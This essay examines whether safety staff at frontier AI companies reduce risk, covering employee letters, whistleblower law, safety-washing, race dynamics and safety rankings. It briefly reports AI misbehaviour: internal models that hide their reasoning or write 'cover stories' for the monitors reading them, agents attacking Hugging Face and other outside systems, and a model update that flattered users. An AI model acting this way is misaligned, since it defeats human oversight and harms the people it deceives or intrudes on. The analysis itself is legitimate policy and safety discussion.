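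Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter far too mild. He objected to its opening, which says that AI could make the world dramatically better but that this "is not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapse was small or very large, the authorities would close it, and nobody would start by praising the better commute. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but thinks too many people would have refused to sign a more strongly worded letter.

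Company leaders responded warmly. Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The government, which the signatories had addressed, was not as receptive. In September, President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive. In October, the White House set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The task force still falls far short of an international effort to develop ways to slow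 AI.

### Criticism from people who stayed

In September, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks went further than the letter by publicly agreeing with much of Coxon's resignation post. His resignation gave them an occasion to speak, and their agreement made it hard to dismiss him as a young man with a grudge.

How much they risked is less clear. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is no more alarming than Dario Amodei's. When Hubinger wrote later that month that AI was developing too fast to keep safe, he was quoting an essay by Amodei. Anthropic evidently tolerates employees who call the whole industry dangerous. An employee who announced that next month's Claude model was unfit for sale would test that tolerance far more. Hubinger came closest to this when he wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence, which is a judgement on work he leads.

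Employees with more specific complaints have mostly spoken anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, these models have been difficult or impossible to control. Some hide their reasoning, or write a harmless "cover story" for the monitors that read it. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

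That last complaint seems to contradict Marks, who wrote that the most senior people worry most. Both could be right, because an executive can worry about superintelligence and still underrate a fault in the model due out next month. But "many employees" doesn't give a number, and some of the sources worked outside the companies. Readers also can't tell whether the typical source ran the tests or heard about them from others. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers less than two months earlier, so its staff had good reason to withhold their names, but this makes their claims harder to check.

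One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson correctly answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal would also make employees' freedom to speak more important, since customers and most outside researchers would never see the models misbehave.

### Should worried employees call for a halt?

Bagiński and Buteau (2025) argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that employees who privately want a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) should say so publicly. They wrote that many people who join frontier companies to reduce the danger think the AGI race is unacceptably likely to end in catastrophe. If these employees keep quiet, outsiders can't learn how common this view is, and the employees may slowly absorb the company's outlook. Their silence also makes it easier for people who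 join for the money to claim they joined for safety.

Besides individual statements, the two authors asked employees with influence to press their company to promise not to retaliate against staff who speak out, and to say so publicly if it refuses. They also said that people who worry about AI should praise those who join a company and speak out, and be deeply suspicious of those who join and say nothing.

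Nanda gave the fullest reply from inside a company, in the discussion below the post. He did not think a ban was politically achievable. He expected his call for one to do no good if nobody noticed it, and if people did, senior colleagues might come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers. He would then find it harder to persuade them to use safer techniques or make the right decision in a crisis. He recommended using internal memos and company chat channels instead, where staff can give frank opinions to the people who build the models without causing problems for the press office.

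Nanda also described how a large company controls what its staff say in the media. It permits interviews by people it trusts not to produce an embarrassing headline, and its communications department often demands the right to edit a podcast. A researcher who used an interview to call for a halt would probably keep the job but lose permission to give interviews. Ignoring a later instruction to stay off podcasts might be a reason for dismissal. Nanda considered this normal corporate caution and weak evidence of how the company treats safety, because the people who approve interviews don't decide how to train models. He advised audiences to assume that anyone who represents a large company is holding something back.

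Soares found that advice alarming because listeners who hear a cheerful alignment researcher conclude that scientists have the problem under control. He said that several elected officials had noticed that company researchers talk about risk but never ask the world to stop everyone, including their own employer. He thought a researcher need only mention in passing that the situation is crazy and a halt would be better, then go back to the technical subject. He thought that a company that withdrew permission over such a remark was using its alignment researchers for what he called "alignmentwashing", and that they could probably do equally good work elsewhere.

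Other insiders' experiences support each side. Someone who works on capabilities at Anthropic wrote that a worldwide moratorium would be a substantial improvement, and that saying such things inside the company brought little social penalty. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even when losing the job would hardly have mattered. This person now thinks most people in an organisation watch to see what others will say, so a few who speak honestly can change more than years of quiet influence. Another commenter warned that if a community expects employees to call for a halt, some will do it to please their friends, and the statements will be weaker evidence of what employees believe.

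Nanda doubted that even 50 employees, out of thousands, would publicly ask for everyone to be shut down. Soares thought a dozen respected people at one company could start to change its culture. Ten months later more than 1,300 employees, including Nanda, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter doesn't settle the argument, because it asked for the option of slowing down, which Nanda called "obviously good", rather than the halt he had thought few would support. It does show that many employees will take a public position if it is moderate and their colleagues take it too.

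### What the law protects

The signatories of the 2024 open letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal. California partly addressed this with SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers from punishing certain employees for certain disclosures and from using contracts to prevent those disclosures.

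The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". Under the act, this is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

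An employee who shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal wins unless the company proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors every quarter. This meets much of the second demand of 2024, except for the independent organisation.

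But the act doesn't cover many of the people and complaints in this debate. Coxon trained models, so he was probably not a covered employee. Journalists and METR are not on the list of protected recipients, so the act would not protect someone fired for telling METR too much. And an employee who thinks the whole race is reckless has nothing to report under the act, because racing is legal.

Older laws offer some further protection. California protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager, so an engineer outside the safety team would be protected when reporting a suspected violation of SB 53. New York's general whistleblower law also covers former employees and contractors, and it protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even where nobody has broken a law. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects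 employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, has applied to Anthropic since its stock market listing in November. An employee who believes that Anthropic has misled investors about the safety of its models may therefore have better federal protection than one who believes only that the models are unsafe.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people throughout the country who report serious AI dangers, whether or not the conduct was illegal. Garekar's account of Congress gives little reason to expect it to pass soon. Even a strong law mostly helps people after they have been punished for speaking out. A researcher who wins a lawsuit may get compensation or the job back two years later, but the model they were worried about will have been on sale for most of that time.

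### Whether speaking out has changed a decision

The clearest success at an AI company came before any of these letters. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Within about two months, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. The employees had made a specific demand, managers had defended the contract, and the resignations showed that staff were willing to leave. But the contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, and most of the protesters were not safety staff. OpenAI's removal of the non-disparagement terms in 2024 was a similar victory, since the company gave up little except control over its critics.

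*Pacing the Frontier* is a weaker case because its signatories made no request that a company could refuse. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the growing concern, but a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the Hugging Face attack had changed how the companies thought about building larger models safely. The attack came first and probably prompted many of the signatures, so it could explain both the letter and the pauses.

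In November OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow time for more security. Such a delay costs a frontier company far more than losing a small contract cost Google. If employees' objections caused the delay, it would be the best evidence so far that staff can change an expensive decision by speaking up, but the spokesperson mentioned only the need for security.

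## Counting the ways inside safety work can raise the risk

Safety staff can do their jobs well and still add to the total risk from AI. Their research may make models more useful and so speed up development. Their presence may win the company trust it hasn't earned, and the job may change what they believe. A company with many safety staff may also decide that it would be the safest winner of the AI race, and speed up its work for that reason.

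### When a safety method improves the product

Joe Rogero, who advises engineers against taking any job at a frontier AI company, thinks most of the safety work at these companies already helps them build stronger models or gives them an excuse to. He therefore thinks managers won't need to order safety researchers to do capabilities work. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

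In this method, people say which of two answers from a model they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the first model to give answers the second one scores highly. Safety researchers worked on the method because people can recognise many goals they can't write down as a formula. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Dario Amodei and Jan Leike used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

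By early 2022 OpenAI was using the method on language models. GPT-3 often continued the text of a request instead of answering it, so it was not much use to ordinary customers. The people OpenAI paid to compare answers preferred those of a model trained on feedback to GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and launched it that November, and its rivals rushed to catch up.

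Rogero's example is good, but it doesn't show how much sooner the race began because of the method. OpenAI could have made GPT-3 more helpful without it, for instance by training the model only on examples of good answers. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research, still defended it in 2023, arguing that if researchers had avoided the method, people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more sudden when they realized their mistake.

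The same method that trains models to refuse dangerous requests also contributed to the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Its history complicates Holden Karnofsky's hope that rivals will copy cheap precautions. A precaution that improves the product earns a company more than it costs, so rivals copy it fastest, but it may also speed them up the most. By contrast, a filter against questions about biological weapons doesn't make any model more capable, and it turns away some customers.

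Researchers therefore have some choice about how much they speed things up. One OpenAI researcher wrote in an online discussion that they had never worked on improving the feedback method, despite many opportunities, and had only studied how it goes wrong. Rogero warns that companies can benefit from even this kind of work. They can use tests for dangerous abilities as training targets, and a better understanding of a network's inner workings could help them make it more efficient. Both are possible, but he gives no example of either as clear as ChatGPT.

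### Eight riskier releases or twelve safer ones

Suppose a company plans eight releases over a few years, and each has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each release. Here that is 1 − 0.96⁸, or 27.9 percent. Now suppose safety staff cut p to 3 percent, but their work also allows the company to make twelve releases in the same period. The overall chance rises to 1 − 0.97¹², or 30.6 percent, even though each release is safer.

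At 3 percent each, ten releases would give an overall chance of 26.3 percent and eleven would give 28.5 percent. The staff have therefore lowered the overall risk if the company adds two releases, but raised it if the company adds three. When p is small, the overall chance is roughly n × p, so the break-even point is about 8 × 4 ÷ 3, or 10.7 releases. Cutting the risk of each release by a quarter lowers the overall risk only if the number of releases grows by less than about a third.

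These figures are invented, and the result depends on assuming that extra releases add danger. The danger may instead come from a fixed series of eight model generations, after which the problem is either solved or not. In that case, faster development would add no releases, and the staff would have cut the overall chance from 27.9 to 21.6 percent. But governments and outside researchers would have less time to prepare between generations.

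A rival's response can also cancel out a safety gain. Suppose two companies each make eight releases, and each release has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 48.0 percent. Now suppose safety work lets the first company make ten releases at 3 percent each, and the second responds with one extra release at 4 percent. The first company can truthfully announce that its own risk has fallen from 27.9 to 26.3 percent, but the combined risk has risen to 48.9 percent.

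Finding out which case applies would take three measurements that no company publishes. The first is how far safety work reduces the chance of disaster per release. Disasters are too rare to count, so researchers would need to count near misses, using tests that the models don't recognise as tests. The second is how many releases the safety work made possible. Internal records could show whether a launch was held up by a missing safeguard or by a shortage of chips. The third, and the hardest to measure, is how many of a rival's releases were a response to the company's own.

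Two commenters on Rogero's essay disagreed about a similar calculation. One assumed that the companies have a 20 percent chance of solving alignment for superintelligence, and that non-profit researchers would have an 80 percent chance if they had enough time. A new recruit might raise the companies' chance by 0.01 percentage points but also speed up development, which would leave the non-profits less time. Assuming the two chances are independent and either group's success would be enough, the recruit does more harm than good if the non-profits' chance falls by more than 0.0025 percentage points.

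The other commenter thought such figures unrealistic, because successful alignment research will probably look like ordinary machine learning, and some outsiders' preferred theoretical methods are almost certain to fail. If the non-profits' chance were 5 percent instead of 80, the recruit could set them back nearly five times as much before doing harm. So the disagreement is largely about who is likely to solve the problem, and much less about whether safety work speeds companies up.

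Amodei has come to accept that better precautions are not enough if development is too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) says that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

### Trust that the company may not have earned

Remmelt Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed roles at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, although some were in IT support or general software engineering. He worried that the companies would use their alignment research to look responsible, which would help them avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. This is safety-washing, the use of safety work or language to gain trust that a company's conduct does not justify. 80,000 Hours removed one of the roles he had flagged, but nine months later he found that little else had changed.

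The best evidence that a reputation for safety attracts recruits comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. So the reputation puts useful pressure on rivals, but it also strengthens Anthropic, and many of the recruits don't work on safety.

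Shaya Zarkesh recalls in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he joined Anthropic in October 2024 largely because he believed its founders understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He then did reinforcement learning research to help models use computers, which is capabilities work, and later led a team that built research infrastructure.

The evidence that safety staff help companies resist regulation is weaker. In October somebody leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some of its ideas were too new to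 put into legal language. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that Congress treats a bill as what the company is asking for.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and Amodei now wants a law that limits how fast AI can improve itself. This support for regulation carries a danger, because legislators may assume that a draft from the company with the most respected safety staff is as strict as any reasonable law could be.

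When asked whether he would rather the companies spent less on safety, Ellen said he would prefer them to leave nearly ceremonial posts empty and admit they were being reckless. He would welcome safety staff who persuaded a company to limit what its models are for, since makers of other machines start by doing that. Another commenter thought even someone in a ceremonial post could leave a written record of warnings and be ready to act if the company's internal politics changed. Ellen doubted such people would ever act. Some safety staff have since resigned with public warnings or shared evidence with METR, though the dismissals at OpenAI suggest why others might hesitate.

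Trust in a company is harmful only to the extent that it exceeds what the company deserves. The best documented example is Anthropic's August Risk Report, whose public version left out doubts that the private version included. Because careful staff had done the analysis, the public wording was more believable than it should have been.

### What the job does to the people who take it

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore (2025) tells people who took a job at a frontier company to influence it that they are "deluded" and should quit. She admits that they will find it hard to give up the money, the prestige and the hope that the company will solve the problem. When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, she posted the word "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*.

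A reader who had no firm view on her conclusion put the argument more carefully. People underestimate how much money and status affect their judgement, and most think they influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them. They can't all be right, because whatever influence one person has, someone else receives. A safety researcher won't necessarily be the one who changes, but a newcomer who spends all day with hundreds of people who share an outlook is more likely to shift towards it than to change all their minds.

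Former employees describe something like this. Zarkesh writes that he did not see until he left how much his reasoning had served his interests. He had been proud of his work and found it deeply unsettling to think it might have done harm. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at the company three years earlier.

But changing jobs changes who a person talks to as well as their salary. Zarkesh spent the three months after he left in hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and became more convinced that he had been right to leave. He may have learned things that Anthropic's staff can't see from inside. He may also have absorbed the views of the people he was talking to, as he had absorbed his colleagues' views at Anthropic. One of Rogero's commenters similarly argued that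 a pleasant non-profit job makes it convenient to believe that ordinary machine learning won't solve alignment, just as a high salary makes it convenient to believe that it will.

The simplest version of Elmore's argument also fits Anthropic badly. High pay has not persuaded Evan Hubinger or Samuel Marks that AI is safe. Their jobs are more likely to have changed their views on what they should do about the danger, and on whether Anthropic should be the company that builds superintelligence. One way to detect such a change would be to ask new staff to write down what would make them resign, then check the list every year.

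### The most careful company's reason to race

Amodei argues that a careful company can reduce the risk from the whole industry by competing at the frontier, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". The company can publish safety methods for others to adopt, make responsible practices a selling point, and give the public detailed analyses of the dangers. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". But he thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, since Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead.

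In the latest example, Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident forced the decision.

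*Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) gives a further reason to want careful companies in front. Scott Alexander would prefer a global pause, but he wants a backup plan in case governments never agree to one. The careful companies would then pause for as long as their lead over the careless ones lasted, and use their most advanced models for alignment research. They would release a superintelligence only when somebody worse was about to. He accepts that this is dangerous but can't think of a better backup. The plan depends on careful companies having a long lead and excellent alignment teams, so both a safety researcher and an engineer who extends the lead may be doing good.

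The plan gives much less time if the lead is short. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend. That is very little time to solve a problem that, as Hubinger says, the company has no plan for. CA23 does accept, however, that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices.

Zarkesh dated his letter 26 November and updated it on 1 December, when it became widely known. He praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work on regulation, its embedded evaluators and the training delay, and he thinks Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he says he left partly because he increasingly doubted that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

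Most of his former colleagues, Zarkesh explains, sincerely believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. If so, altruism seems to require keeping it ahead, and a precaution that might lose it the lead starts to look irresponsible. Zarkesh says that while he was there, the bar for taking such precautions seemed disturbingly high. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see faster progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He counts the dropped promise to pause among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

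The belief also gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its rivals. If OpenAI were nearly as careful, Anthropic would find it harder to justify its own speed. Zarkesh thinks this has made the company dogmatic about its competitors and China, and has hindered cooperation with them.

Two well-meaning companies could each raise the risk of catastrophe by hurrying to beat the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that each believes it would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it won the race, and that its rival would have a 20 percent chance. Each can justify hurrying even if that raises its own chance to 15 percent, because 15 is still less than 20. But if the two are equally careful, and the true chance for each is 15 percent without hurrying and 20 percent with it, each has added 5 percentage points of risk to beat a rival that was no more dangerous.

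Good safety staff make it easier for a company to believe it is better than its competitors, and also make that belief more likely to be true. A company with an incentive to distrust a competitor may still be right to do so, and OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI also announced a training pause before Anthropic did and later cancelled a model, which a thoroughly careless company would not have done. Zarkesh doesn't estimate how much Anthropic sped up the race. He also worked on capabilities, so his account is better evidence of how the company made competitive decisions than of what its safety staff achieved.

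Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, accepts that it may be hard to say whether someone should build a dangerous technology on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he insists that anyone who builds it for that reason must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei can point to his proposals for legislation and his call for cooperation with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the proposals a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, a few months' lead is worth much less than the trust that Zarkesh says Anthropic has damaged.

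A careful company could also use its position to pause first. Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one company stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody follows. The company would lose some of its lead but would not be out of the race for good. The pause would also test whether rivals were racing mainly because they feared each other.

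OpenAI made a smaller gesture on 22 November, when it published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining. Such figures reveal how fast the models are improving, and companies normally guard them closely. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", though he warns that the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits it. He also criticises Amodei for giving it only a sentence in the essay of 30 November. That essay appeared before the letter attracted attention, so it was not a reply, and Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited by Faisal (2026) in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*. Anthropic could still answer by publishing comparable figures, though it would lose some of the secrecy that protects its lead.

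## Comparing AI companies with each other and with other industries

If safety staff make a company safer, companies with many of them should behave better than companies with few. Among American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best-known safety teams. Meta's is less prominent, and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) seems to have hardly any safety staff. Five companies are too few for a statistical test, but banks, Boeing and NASA offer decades of evidence about employees whose job is to tell their bosses to stop.

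### Grades, papers and head counts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that has long campaigned for slower AI development. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using company documents, research papers, benchmarks, news reports and a questionnaire. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies against fixed standards. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six results.

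The table shows the five American companies' results and the number of safety papers each published between January 2023 and May 2026. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
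| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Safety papers | 46 | 28 | 40 | 9 | 0 |

The three companies that publish the most safety research got the three best grades, and xAI, which had no papers on the institute's list, failed. This is roughly the order we would expect if safety researchers make their companies safer. But even Anthropic got only a D+ for existential safety, the problem that many of its researchers joined to work on.

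The paper count covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. Anthropic's count rose from 11 papers in 2024 to 20 in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 12 to 9. Jan Leike and John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, so the shift may only reflect researchers changing employers, though numbers this small also change by chance.

A count of staff would be more useful, but companies rarely publish one. The institute asked companies how many full-time technical safety staff they had. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers, while the Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+". Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

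The evidence about xAI comes mostly from people who left. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February. One former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. An engineer, Devin Kim, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). People who left in frustration or are suing are not neutral witnesses. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but xAI had not returned the questionnaire, so they had less information about it than about its American rivals.

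### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025 without a system card. A day earlier, the version of Grok that answers people on Musk's social network X had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release of Grok 4 reckless, and Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who was working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Outsiders had to take his word for it until 20 August, when xAI published a card, six weeks after the launch.

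Marks and Barak worked for xAI's competitors, whose records were also imperfect, as Marks acknowledged. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published a short report on it about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Opus 4 on the day of its release. xAI was therefore the worst of the four, but the others had no firm rule of publishing on launch day.

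If Hendrycks was right, someone at xAI had done at least some of the testing, but the company lacked a leader who thought the public should see the results before using the model. A larger safety team could have written the model card sooner but couldn't have made Musk publish it. Since January 2026, California has required a report with each new frontier model, so a company that publishes one today may only be obeying the law.

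### Why the ranking says little about safety staff

A chief executive who worries about catastrophe will probably hire safety researchers and also take other precautions independently of them. Anthropic's founders held back the first Claude without anyone having to persuade them. If Anthropic is more careful than xAI, its founders could be the reason both for its caution and for its safety staff. A company can also hire more safety researchers because its models are unusually dangerous and need more testing, just as a hospital that treats the sickest patients employs more doctors than a village clinic and still has more deaths.

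The experts also had to rely heavily on what companies publish. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. One of its indicators rewards companies for cooperating with it by answering the questionnaire, and another rewards them for agreeing with critics of the industry by endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. These problems probably don't explain the whole ranking, because the five companies stay in the same order if one averages the letter grades without the information-sharing area. But the experts graded safety frameworks mainly on their wording, which a company can improve without changing what it does. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, scored reasonably well while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

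The wording of promises to pause is also a poor guide. Google DeepMind's first safety framework said it "would" pause development or deployment if its protections fell behind. The second version said it "may" do so, and the third made no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest danger level with one to develop "with mitigations". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats these changes, along with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them. xAI's framework still promises to shut a system down fully until the company has found a more targeted response, but the experts found no procedure there that connects dangerous test results to decisions about releases.

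The break-ins of 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the ranking, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all entered outside organisations' systems. At least two of Anthropic's incidents had already happened when the experts gave it the best overall grade, but even Anthropic didn't know about them yet. These incidents don't show that safety staff are useless, because companies with stronger models run more hacking tests, and a company that never searches for incidents, as Anthropic did, will have fewer on record.

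The experts were right about one weakness. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished their work on a recent model only after many OpenAI employees were using it. The experts advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins. In the same month that the institute published this advice, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI.

Testing models directly avoids some of the problems with judging companies by their paperwork. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks. This comes closer to measuring what safeguards staff achieve. But the index covers product safety, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still break out of its test environment.

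Comparing each company with itself as its safety team gains or loses influence would be better, since it would rule out many of the lasting differences between companies. There are too few AI companies to learn much this way, but there are enough banks to use this method on them.

### Risk managers in American banks

Banks employ risk managers to stop their colleagues from making dangerous loans and trades, and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 tested them all at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. They measured the standing of the person in charge of risk rather than the number of risk managers, including whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.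 They combined this with information about the board's risk committee, such as how often it met and whether its members had banking experience.

Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and better profits and share returns. They also had less tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by a bank's average share return on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. For example, a bank whose shares fell by an average of 7 percent on those days had more tail risk than one whose shares fell by 4 percent. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have less tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

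Cautious banks may simply appoint powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by controlling for each bank's permanent characteristics, which in effect compares a bank with itself in different years. That removes the influence of a long tradition of caution, but not that of a new chief executive who promotes the risk officer and cuts back on risky loans in the same year.

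Whom the chief risk officer reports to seems to matter too. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive.

These studies suggest that an outsider should ask about the rank, pay and access of an AI company's head of safety before the number of safety researchers. Anthropic would do well on rank, because its Responsible Scaling Officer is a co-founder. But he also has a senior role in developing its models, and a bank regulator would be alarmed if a chief risk officer also ran the trading desk.

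### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few people to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some engineers whom Boeing employs and pays to approve designs on its behalf. No AI safety researcher has this power to give approval on a regulator's behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the report of an investigation by the majority staff of the House transportation committee (2020), cites an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when the company was still seeking approval for the aircraft. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39 percent had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29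 percent were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes. But the investigators also found that several of the authorised employees knew about a serious warning, and found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA about it. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Telling the FAA could have been expensive for Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

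The FAA was not always reliable either. Its managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists in a dispute over how well the MAX's design protected the rudder cables.

In December 2020 Congress banned Boeing's managers from interfering with the authorised employees and gave the FAA a say in choosing them. In February 2024 an expert panel told the FAA that Boeing had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still influence these employees' salaries and layoff rankings.

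### Challenger and Columbia

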